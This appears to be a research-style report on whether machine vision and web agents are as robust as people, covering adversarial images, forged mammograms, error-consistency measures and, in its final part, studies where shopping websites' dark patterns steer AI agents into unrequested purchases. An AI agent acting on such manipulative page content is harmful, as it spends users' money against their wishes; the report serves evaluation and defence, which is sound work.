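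The estimate for people is also generous, because it counts them as right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, so they can't score below the network. If they had misread 2% of those pictures, their total would fall to about 89%. More importantly, as the team warns, nobody designed the attack to fool people. The estimate also relies on only three colleagues, who already knew the data set, which is why the team put some of the pictures in an online quiz for others to try.

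Other evidence suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large to guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely noticed attacks with small budgets but were much better at spotting those at 8/255. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the viewers who mistook a house for a road were a lecture audience choosing from a short list of answers. They also mistook a picture of the sea for a mountain, as the network had. These two examples are only anecdotal, but they are consistent with the results on CIFAR-10.

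Shared mistakes don't show that a network sees as people do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) altered random noise until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which such images can vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20. The network therefore classifies as cats a vast number of images that no person would. Even the most robust of the 18 networks they tested were still far from human perception on this measure.

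### Where the benchmark stands

Progress on CIFAR-10 has nearly stopped. In April 2026, the 73.71% network still ranked first on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these attacks, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed it first in June. A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on the standard attacks, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score to 73.10%.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended networks in this category, none published after 2024. He also found that robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered photographs. The ten most robust networks classify 93.65% of them correctly on average, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended network.

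The leaderboard still uses the original labels for all 10,000 pictures. Deleting the 727 invalid ones would only partly fix the problem, because attack programs compute new changes for every network and may spoil different pictures each time. Someone would have to check the altered pictures again for each new entry.

### Robust past the point where the answer changes

A network with a perfect score on this benchmark would have to call a picture a horse even after it had come to look like a dog to everyone. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, had already shown that this kind of mistake is real. In an ordinary adversarial example, the picture keeps its meaning and the machine changes its answer. They looked for the reverse. Write O(x) for the label that people give an image x. They wanted a change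 δ such that

f(x + δ) = f(x),  O(x + δ) ≠ O(x),  and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In other words, people now see something else, and the machine doesn't react.

One of their examples is a handwritten 3 that turns into a 5 when 20 pixels change. Suppose a different alteration scatters 40 faint specks across the background and leaves the digit clearly a 3. A network trained to ignore any change of up to 40 pixels will ignore the specks, but it will also label the 5 a 3. Lowering the limit to 19 pixels allows the network to recognize the 5, but the specks may then fool it. No pixel limit handles both pictures correctly.

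A better measure of size would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Such a measure would always place two 3s closer together than a 3 and a 5. Anyone who had it could classify a new digit without the network by finding the nearest labelled example.

The team tested the argument on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, their program found a similar digit of another class and moved the original towards it, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

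They tested these digits on a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Consistent with that guarantee, the network gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 digits. But its label matched what people now saw for only 63% of them, and for only 12% of the digits altered by hand, which is about what guessing would achieve. Less robust networks matched people more often. On the program's digits whose meaning had changed, an undefended network matched people 51% of the time, while five defended networks did so between 8% and 27% of the time.

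Networks can learn this excessive robustness because their training data are too tidy. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a poor guide to whether a digit outside MNIST is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well among MNIST's neat, centred digits, and attacks barely change it. A network that relies on it will look accurate and robust until somebody redraws the digit. When the team shifted and rotated the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

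The better answer for the altered 3 is 5, even if one counts it as a 3 because the attacker started from one. The network receives only the pixels, and an honest person could have written exactly the same image as a 5. The network has to give the same answer in both cases, and people write far more 5s than attackers forge from 3s.

It is possible to measure how much of a system's robustness is excessive if the correct answer after each change is known. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) did this with artificial networks of linked items, built from known statistical rules, so that the researchers could calculate the best possible classification after adding each link. Their measure of over-robustness is

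1 − (robustness while the right answer stays the same) / (total robustness).

If a system keeps its answer through ten added links but the right answer changes after eight, its over-robustness is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. Nobody has rules for determining when the right answer changes for photographs, so researchers have to ask people again.

This matters less at present for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. The limit of 0.4 in the digit experiment is almost 13 times the limit of 8/255 for photographs, and most attacked photographs kept their meaning. The best network still got 1,902 valid pictures wrong, so its main fault is that it changes its answer too easily. Tramèr and colleagues expected that once networks became robust enough, they would start to make the opposite mistake on photographs, keeping the same answer when the picture's meaning had changed. Regulators could avoid this by requiring robustness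 only within the range of changes that people tolerate, but somebody would have to check that a picture changed by an attacker still shows the same thing.

### Mammograms with tumours added or erased

Whether a woman has breast cancer doesn't depend on what anyone sees in her mammogram. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used 4,346 images from 1,284 women in Pittsburgh. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the others had stayed free of it for at least a year. The researchers trained one AI system to detect cancer and another to add cancerous tissue to images of healthy breasts and remove it from images of diseased ones.

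They then gave the detector altered versions of the test images it had classified correctly. When the alteration had removed a cancer, the detector reported none in 42 of 44 cases. When the alteration had added a cancer, the detector reported one in 209 of 319 cases. In total, 251 of 363 altered images (69.1%) fooled it.

Whether the detector made a mistake depends on whether it was supposed to describe the image or the patient. Zhou and colleagues scored it by AUC, the chance that it rates a random cancer image as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Its AUC was 0.82 on real images and 0.94 on altered ones, if the correct answer was what the altered image appeared to show. Its answers on the altered images were still wrong about the patients.

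Five breast-imaging radiologists, whose experience ranged from less than one year to 14 years, then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images, or 46% on average. They also rejected some real images, and the two who did worst on those recognised only 61% and 65% of them. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and took a second test with new images. Two became better at spotting altered images, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%.

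These figures don't show whether the radiologists were harder to fool than the detector, because the detector had to diagnose cancer and couldn't call an image fake, while the radiologists were only asked to spot fakes. The detector was also mediocre, missing 30 of the 74 real cancers in the test, and the images had lower resolution than those used in clinics.

Still, human performance is clearly too low a standard here, because experts missed about half of the forgeries and a patient could die if one goes undetected. But a better image classifier can't solve the whole problem. If someone erases a tumour perfectly, the result could be a genuine mammogram of a healthy woman, just as the altered 3 could be a genuine 5. "No cancer" is then the best answer anyone can give from the picture alone. To do better, a hospital needs other evidence, such as the patient's earlier scans or a record showing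 that nobody altered the file after the scanner produced it.

Other attacks on medical images leave the tumour visible. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, pixel changes of 0.004, about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, can cut the accuracy of AI systems to 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. Human-level robustness would be enough against this attack, because a radiologist would still see the tumour.

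### Later medical evidence

Forgery has since become much easier. Zhou's team had to train its own image generator, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two general-purpose ones, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. The generators used written findings from real reports to produce 1,280 chest X-rays showing diseases such as pneumonia. Four radiologists judged these and 320 real X-rays, one at a time. They correctly identified 45.0% of the artificial images and 92.4% of the real ones. They identified only 34.0% of the artificial images that a generator had made from a real X-ray of a healthy person.

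Asking radiologists to watch for fakes would therefore produce many false alarms. If a hospital had 10,000 X-rays and ten were fake, its radiologists would, at these rates, flag four or five fakes and about 760 genuine images. The study recommends clear labels and tracking where each image came from, neither of which relies on spotting fakes by eye. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* likewise treats a fake image as a separate problem from the misreading of a real one.

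Outside evidence also lets researchers compare machines and doctors on images that nobody has tampered with, and either can be more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study that checked X-ray readings against CT scans. A radiologist was right 90% of the time and the AI 76%. In another study, of chest X-rays, an algorithm detected 95.0% of critical findings and radiologists 84.4%. If the radiologists' own opinions had been the standard, no algorithm could have scored higher than they did.

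The same approach works for robustness. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read 720 mammogram examinations that the researchers had blurred by different amounts to compare how blur affects people and machines. Biopsies had found cancer in 62 of the breasts. The biopsy results would show that a machine was more robust than people if it detected those cancers through heavier blur than the radiologists could.

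### How to tell which kind of task it is

Suppose everyone who looks carefully at an image gives the same answer. If further evidence could show that they were all wrong, a machine can be right where people are wrong, and a standard above human level has a clear meaning. If no evidence could show this, their answer is correct, and a machine that keeps giving a different answer is wrong, even if it seems robust.

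People with time to look carefully can correct people with less time, so a machine can beat someone who glimpsed a picture for a fifteenth of a second even if people supply the labels. The unaltered photograph can also serve as evidence of the right answer. This is how LAION-C could report that a model outperformed people on pictures covered in stickers, which hid parts of the objects but didn't turn them into different ones.

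A biopsy can show that every radiologist who read a scan was wrong about a tumour. Developers should therefore test a detector against biopsies and later diagnoses, and aim to exceed radiologists' accuracy if they can. Radiologists' opinions are useful for setting a minimum standard, for instance that faint noise in a scan must not make the detector miss a tumour that any radiologist would see.

Whether software can be right about a picture of a cat when people are wrong depends on what the user wants to know. Someone sorting holiday photographs wants to know what each one shows, and no other evidence can overrule what careful viewers see. If an alteration has made the cat look convincingly like a dog, the software should label it a dog. But someone with a camera on the cat flap wants to know whether their cat came home. The animal's microchip could prove that everyone who watched the video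 mistook a neighbour's cat for theirs, so a system that also reads the chip can do better than people.

A self-driving car needs to know both what a road sign shows and what the legal speed limit is. Signs exist for people to read, so the car should read any sign that drivers can still read. But drivers who pass a prankster's fake 60 mph sign may all read it correctly and still be wrong about the limit, which is in the highway authority's records. The car should report that the sign shows 60, but check its map before speeding up.

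## Whether "human level" can be measured

"As robust as a person" can mean at least three things: that the machine gets no more altered pictures wrong than people do, that it starts to fail at the same level of blur or frost as they do, or that it fails on the same pictures.

Performing at human level could mean matching people's error rate, their tolerance of conditions such as fog, or the particular mistakes they make, and a machine can do one of these without the others. Suppose people and a machine each misread 50 of 1,000 street scenes. Their error rates are equal, but if all of the people's mistakes are in fog and all of the machine's are in clear weather, they differ in how well they tolerate fog and share no errors.

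### Counting shared errors

Two observers who are usually right will agree about most pictures even if they work in completely different ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured error consistency with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It considers only whether each observer is right or wrong about each picture, and ignores which answer they give. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be about

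c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Write c_obs for the share in the actual results. Then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would produce.

If two observers are each right 90% of the time, by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of the pictures. If the actual figure is 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. Out of 100 pictures, each observer gets ten wrong, and they share five of those errors instead of the one expected by chance.

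*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. For two equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.44 is what we would see if one copied the other's result on 44% of the pictures and worked independently on the rest.

This interpretation fails when one observer is much more accurate. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 90%. Even if the person also fails on every picture the machine gets wrong, the two agree on only 91% of the pictures. They would agree on 89.2% by chance alone, so κ can't exceed about 0.17. If the machine never makes a mistake, κ is 0.

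A standard that demanded a high κ would therefore reject a machine for making too few mistakes. The measure is more useful for diagnosis. If a machine is about as accurate as people but scores low, engineers have reason to look for mistakes on pictures that nearly everyone gets right.

### From three networks to 52

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks on pictures distorted in twelve ways. The people gave 82,880 answers in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories. They did better than the networks on nearly all the distortions. Under strong noise, one network labelled almost every picture a bottle.

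The researchers then trained networks on the distorted pictures, and the networks beat people on the distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on pictures covered in black and white specks did no better than guessing when the noise was in shades of grey, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A developer who knows which distortions a test contains can therefore build a system that reaches human level on each of them but still fails on a distortion outside the test.

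By 2021 some networks no longer needed this special training. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with several kinds of noise, and compared the results with 85,120 answers from 90 people. Two models, Noisy Student and a large vision transformer, were more accurate than people overall.

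| Model | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| Large vision transformer (14 million training images) | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 54.5% | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| AlexNet | 43.4% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was the most accurate model, yet its errors matched people's hardly better than those of AlexNet, a 2012 network that got about half as many pictures right. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, had the highest error consistency with people of all 52 models, but people were considerably more consistent with one another. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people still outperformed them, but not on the other twelve.

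Klein and colleagues reanalysed these results and found that the gap in κ between people and machines, roughly 0.2, is probably real, but that many of the differences between models could be noise. In their simulations, an experiment with 400 pictures gives a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide around a single κ. Part of the gap may also arise because people have similar accuracies, which raises the maximum possible κ between them.

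### Comparing errors at the same difficulty

An average over all strengths of distortion mixes pictures that everyone can read with pictures that nobody can. In March 2026, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, returned to the 2021 data and sorted 14 of the sets by how hard people had found them. They converted each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out scores near 100%. They then calculated

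Δ = (average on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / (standard deviation on undistorted pictures).

On undistorted pictures, the converted scores averaged 2.14, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone scored 75% on a set of blurred pictures, their converted score would be 1.10 and Δ would be about −3.7. A set of low-contrast pictures with the same Δ would count as equally hard, even though the two sets look very different.

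The conditions fell into four groups, from almost normal pictures to ones on which people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group and compared 31 models with people on the rest. On moderately hard pictures, the errors of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, but on harder pictures the order reversed. A developer could therefore improve a model's ranking by changing only the mix of difficulties in the test. Models trained on both pictures and text were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

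The study also distinguishes failing on the same picture from giving the same wrong answer. When contrast was very low, people largely failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. On moderately hard pictures, several models gave wrong answers close to those people gave. For safety, which wrong answer a system gives can matter more than whether it makes an error. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian will probably still slow down, but it may not if it mistakes the cyclist for a signpost.

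### When a machine tolerates more than people

A network can also keep classifying an image correctly after it has been altered too much for people to recognise. In July 2026, Borji published work on patterns that preserve a network's answer, testing them on five people and a second network. People recognised 85% of the original small photographs. Their accuracy fell to 37% when the change had an L2 size of 8, and to 8% at 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. A change of 16, spread evenly, moves every colour value in such a picture by about 74 steps out of 255. The network's answers stayed 100% correct, with almost complete confidence. The 8% figure rests on only twelve answers, so the true value could be as high as 25%, which is still far below the network's accuracy.

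The network's error rate is far lower than people's, but that is because the pattern suits that particular network rather than because it can filter out the noise. The second network did far worse. A person supervising the system couldn't check its answers, and an alarm triggered by a drop in the network's confidence wouldn't go off.

A rule that machines must succeed wherever people succeed doesn't cover these pictures, because people fail on them. A rule that machines must have the same limits as people would forbid the network's behaviour, but it would also forbid a machine from reading a number plate in fog too thick for a driver to read it. A better rule would probably require a system to report that it can't tell what a picture shows when the picture no longer contains usable evidence.

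Adversarial training raised a network's accuracy under ordinary attacks from 0% to 45%, but Borji's patterns still worked every time. Borji reports a correlation of about zero between the two kinds of resistance. Nearly all the defences failed completely, so there was little variation to correlate, but their failure is enough to show that resistance to small changes doesn't set a sensible upper limit.

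Tolerance also varies with the kind of change. In the 2021 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a network was trained to resist computed pixel changes, the worse it handled random distortions. Turning the picture by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy. For the two versions of ResNet-50 in the table, adversarial training lowered accuracy on altered pictures but raised error consistency with people, so it moved the network further from people on one measure and closer on the other.

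### Whether human-like models resist attack better

If models with more human-like vision were also harder to attack, measuring one property might be a way to estimate the other. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) looked for such a link in 118 models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took the models' scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a project that compares artificial and biological vision, and attacked each model with perturbations of up to 1/255.

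Overall, a model's similarity to brains and human behaviour was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack. Average similarity to recordings from the visual brain areas of monkeys explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest attack budget. Performance on engineering tasks, such as recognising low-contrast pictures, explained the most, up to 27%. At the two larger budgets, models that behaved more like people on many of the behavioural benchmarks tended to be easier to attack.

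The exceptions were benchmarks on texture and shape. Some measured how closely a network's responses to textures matched those of neurons. Others used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and checked whether the model named the cat. Models that relied on shape tended to resist attacks better.

With 106 benchmarks, some strong correlations would appear by chance, but the six strongest all concerned texture, so chance is a less likely explanation. Cause and effect are harder to tell apart, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that networks rely more on shape the more adversarial training they receive. The training might therefore produce both the preference for shape and the resistance to attack. A regulator who wants to know whether a system resists attack should attack it, since no general score for human-likeness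 can replace that test.

Which models count as human-like depends partly on the measure. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) used recordings from two monkeys and the internal values of 43 networks to estimate how strongly each picture pushed an observer towards one category or another. The two monkeys' results correlated at 0.57, while the average correlation between a network and the monkeys was 0.29. More accurate networks resembled the monkeys less. By this measure, networks were about as similar to each other as the monkeys were, whereas studies of error consistency had found that networks resembled each other much more than people did. Wichmann and Geirhos argue more generally that a model's quality has many dimensions, which a single ranking can't capture.

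### Which people, and under what conditions

Whether a network reaches human level can depend as much on the people and categories chosen for the test as on the network. Over a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and most people can't name that many. The laboratory studies therefore combined some of the categories into 16 familiar ones, such as "dog" and "chair", so a network isn't penalized for confusing two breeds. The same network might do worse than a dog breeder if both had to choose from the full list.

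Ordinary people can also be poor judges of detailed labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that people without special training largely couldn't distinguish a model's answers from the official labels, and often accepted both. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), expert reviewers spent about 67 seconds on each picture, 14 times as long as paid online workers. The workers sometimes chose a computer-suggested label that the experts agreed was wrong. The experts had more skill and more time, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

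Results also depend on how researchers ask people to label images. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels with a more careful procedure. They found that recent image classifiers had improved substantially less than the original labels suggested.

The two models that beat people in 2021 were compared with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues kept the time short to limit the brain's use of feedback, which most of the networks lacked, and they note that people might have done better with more time. A short viewing time makes sense for comparing mechanisms, but a safety standard should give people the time they would have on the job, which may be half a second for a driver and several minutes for a radiologist.

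A standard also has to specify whether the machine must match one person or a group. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an earlier study in which a panel of five experts reviewed both human and machine answers on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. A machine that is right 90% of the time is then more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their vote. If all five get the same questions wrong, however, voting doesn't help, and the machine is more accurate than the group. Real groups fall between these two cases because people's errors partly overlap.

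Voting also shows why agreement between people isn't a strict ceiling for machines, although Xu and colleagues treat it as one. If 70% of people get a picture right, two people chosen at random will both be right or both be wrong 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). A machine that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, so it could agree with people more than they agree with each other. None of the 31 models came close to doing so.

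Finally, a test exaggerates the difference between people and machines if its pictures are chosen at the point where one side fails. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examines a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise them. At the last step, people's accuracy fell by 71 percentage points on average and that of machines by only 14, which seemed to reveal something special about human vision. When a later experiment instead chose the pictures at the point where a machine failed, the machine had the larger drop.

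### What a specification has to fix in advance

Other areas of AI testing already have rules for reporting human comparisons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions. Developers must also report important differences between the human and AI tests. A robustness standard would need to set these details before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer could look at the results and then choose a human group that the machine beat.

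Take a detector that has to say whether a pedestrian is in view. A usable specification might require the following:

- The developer reports the share of wrong answers, with a separate figure for pictures that at least 95% of people get right.
- The pictures come at random from ordinary road footage, and nobody selects them for being hard for people or for machines.
- The test covers rain, fog, glare and dirt up to the strength at which drivers begin to fail, plus two kinds of distortion that the developer doesn't know about beforehand.
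- The human group consists of 50 licensed drivers with normal eyesight, who each see a picture for half a second and answer alone.
- The detector may do at most one percentage point worse than the average driver, and the developer must show this with 95% confidence.

The allowed margin solves a problem in the 2022 requirements of Hu and colleagues, under which even a network with no shortfall could fail because of statistical uncertainty. It also determines the size of the test. Suppose the machine and the drivers are each right 90% of the time, and the machine and any one driver are right or wrong together on 90% of the pictures. If one driver judges each of n pictures, the uncertainty in the measured difference stays within one percentage point when

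1.645 × √(0.10/n) ≤ 0.01,

which takes about 2,700 pictures, and somewhat more if each driver judges many of them. A margin of a tenth of a point would take a hundred times as many. For errors that are rare but deadly, a one-point margin is far too loose, so the regulator would need either a very large test or a different kind of evidence.

This specification covers only accidental changes. Nobody can say how robust people are to deliberate attacks, because the experiments so far give only a lower bound on how easily a well-informed attacker could fool a driver. A regulator would have to choose an acceptable rate of successful attacks without basing it on human performance.

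## How AI agents and people compare when both are manipulated

AI agents that browse the web can buy goods, tick boxes and share data. Many websites already steer people into doing these things with dark patterns, such as a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. Researchers can therefore test an agent and a person on the same dark pattern. Designers made these patterns to work on people, so any unfairness in the comparison should favour the agent, whereas most of the image experiments used attacks computed on neural networks.

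### Six kinds of trap

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, compared agents and people on 700 tasks. An AI model built the websites for 600 of them, and the other 100 used saved copies of real sites. Each task had a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and a dark pattern that the user could always avoid. Human reviewers threw out almost 70% of the AI's candidate tasks because the trap didn't work, the goal was impossible or the task repeated another one. The traps were of six kinds:

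- Sneaking adds products or costs without asking, for instance by pre-selecting premium delivery.
- Urgency uses countdown timers or claims that stock is running out.
- Misdirection relies on confusing wording, guilt or eye-catching buttons.
- Social proof claims that a product is popular, often with reviews of doubtful origin.
- Obstruction makes an unwelcome choice difficult, such as cancelling a subscription.
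- Forced action presents an unnecessary step, such as creating an account, as if the task required it.

The researchers tested six agents, each consisting of an AI model and software that shows it web pages and carries out its clicks. Four used the same basic software, each with a different model: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two used Claude Sonnet 4 with Magnitude and OpenAI's o3 with Browser Use. Each agent attempted every task ten times. The researchers also recruited 200 people online and didn't tell them about the traps.

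Each attempt received two scores, one for whether the agent achieved the user's goal and one for whether the trap worked. An agent can achieve the goal and still fall for the trap, for example by buying the right bouquet along with a vase the user didn't ask for.

On the 600 generated tasks, the traps worked on agents 59.6–78.5% of the time and on people 31.0% of the time. On the saved real sites, they worked on agents 55.0–71.4% of the time and on people 33.4% of the time, so the artificial websites don't explain the gap. Agents achieved the goal in at least 98.7% of the control versions of the generated tasks, which had no trap. This shows that they could do the shopping itself.

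### What the average hides

The gap between people and agents varies greatly with the kind of trap.

| Kind of trap | People who fell for it | Least affected agent | Most affected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 54.5% | 50.0% | 86.2% |
| Urgency | 22.7% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Misdirection | 23.3% | 47.4% | 65.6% |
| Social proof | 17.7% | 60.0% | 94.1% |
| Obstruction | 44.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
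| Forced action | 33.8% | 45.5% | 72.2% |

On sneaking, people did about as badly as the best agent, which used o3. The paper reports a standard error of two percentage points for the human figure, but that would require about 600 attempts at sneaking tasks alone, and people made only 600 attempts at all the generated tasks combined. They made roughly 90 attempts at sneaking, so the standard error is about five points, which is too large to show whether people or the o3 agent did better.

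People fell for 17.7% of the social proof traps, while five of the six agents fell for at least 87.5%. One agent also reasoned badly about prices, choosing an air fryer because the site had "reduced" it to $882.90, although the alternative cost the same.

The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of traps. Sneaking accounts for 15% of the generated tasks but 45% of the tasks on real sites. If the generated tasks had the same mix as the real sites, people would fall for about 40% of them and the o3 agent for about 57%. The gap would shrink from 29 points to 17, even if people and the agent responded to each kind of trap as before. A rule that agents must do no worse than people would need a separate test for each kind of trap.

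When the researchers told GPT-5 which kind of trap a site contained and how to avoid it, the trap's success rate fell from 70.8% to 39.4%, which was still higher than the rate for people who received no warning. The test also assumed that the trap had already been identified correctly. When the researchers asked models to identify the trap themselves, the models did so at some point in only 63–73% of tasks.

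### Whether stronger models fall for more traps

Cuvin and colleagues found that such tricks worked more often on more capable models. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. Traps worked 43.8% of the time (38.5% according to the paper's main text) on the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters, and 73.7% of the time on the largest, which has 72 billion. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from about 38% to 71% when the limit on its reasoning was raised from 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 16,384. More reasoning made little difference to o3.

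In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it, considered it a possible sign of quality, and bought Air Fryer B.

A weak agent can avoid a trap by never reaching it. The smallest Qwen model achieved the user's goal in 11.7% of attempts and fell for the trap in 43.8%, so at least 44.5% of its attempts ended in neither. The trap worked in at least 79% of the rest (43.8/55.5). For the largest model, that share is between 74% and 100%. The larger model may be more easily fooled, or it may only reach the trap more often.

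Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, published figures that distinguish between the two explanations. They built four websites with dark patterns they could switch on one at a time, and ran six agents on 88 combinations of a task and a dark pattern. A single dark pattern worked 41.1% of the time on average, much less often than in DECEPTICON, but the rate ranged from 12.1% for Agent-E to 72.3% for Skyvern.

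Part of this range reflects incompetence. In 66.3% of its attempts, Agent-E avoided the trap but also failed the task. In a sample of such failures by the weaker agents, the researchers saw some get stuck in loops and others give up before reaching the trap. Agents like this lower the average without showing good judgement.

But incompetence is only part of the explanation. Among completed tasks, the trap worked 28% of the time on Agent-E and 77% of the time on Browser Use, one of the most capable agents in the study. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that the capable agents prioritize finishing the task and accept whatever blocks it, such as a pop-up with one prominent button.

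All six agents ran on GPT-4o in this experiment, so the software around the model must have caused the differences. Cuvin and colleagues had concluded that vulnerability depends mostly on the model, but no two of their six main agents used the same model with different software.

### A study in which agents matched people

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found that AI agents and people were almost equally good at avoiding dark patterns. They wrote a browser extension that inserts dark patterns into 55 live websites, including Amazon and Starbucks, and designed 313 tasks in which the user encounters them. Twenty-nine people took part at a university, thinking the study was about online shopping, and 25 of them believed that the dark patterns were part of the websites. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and the five agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3%, with no statistically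 detectable difference between people and agents.

People fell for 32.5% of the traps, close to the 31.0% in DECEPTICON. The two studies' results differ only for agents, even when the agents use the same model. GPT-5 fell for 31.7% of the traps in one study and 70.8% in the other.

One reason for the gap is that the two studies used different traps. SusBench has no category for obstruction, which worked on agents at least 85.7% of the time in DECEPTICON. Its version of social proof is also easier to resist. In the published example, a site offers a free trial that the user never asked for and adds a line about its popularity, so the agent only has to decline. Agents avoided more than 92% of these traps. In DECEPTICON, some users ask for "the best" product, and an agent that has to judge quality may treat a claim of popularity as evidence. The software also differed, with GPT-5 running in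 Browser Use in one study and in the basic software in the other. But Browser Use did badly in the tests by Ersoy and colleagues, so the software alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

In SusBench, people and agents were weak against the same subtle traps. People avoided 17.6% of the traps that hid information, and agents avoided 8.3–14.7%. This measure is strict because it counts anyone who never opened the link to an extra fee as fooled, including people who wouldn't have minded paying. Both groups also did badly with pre-selected options and confusing wording, but easily resisted guilt-inducing messages.

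How an agent read the page also mattered. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 65.5% of pop-up adverts, while those that also read the page's code avoided at least 93%, probably because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to see. The screenshot-only agents did better on adverts disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 83.9%, while the others avoided between 45% and 69%, in some cases perhaps because their software outlined the button and left out the word "Advertisement" above it.

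### Results from newer models

The agents in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in nine imitation online marketplaces. Every task had exactly one product that best met the user's request. The marketplace never gave false information about that product, but could promote others with sponsored slots, search rankings, badges and prices that rose later in the purchase. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time when the marketplace was neutral and 17.3% of the time when it used these methods.

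Stronger models did better here. In the general shopping tasks, the largest GPT-5.6 model bought the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% of the time with a lot. The smallest model never bought it with little reasoning.

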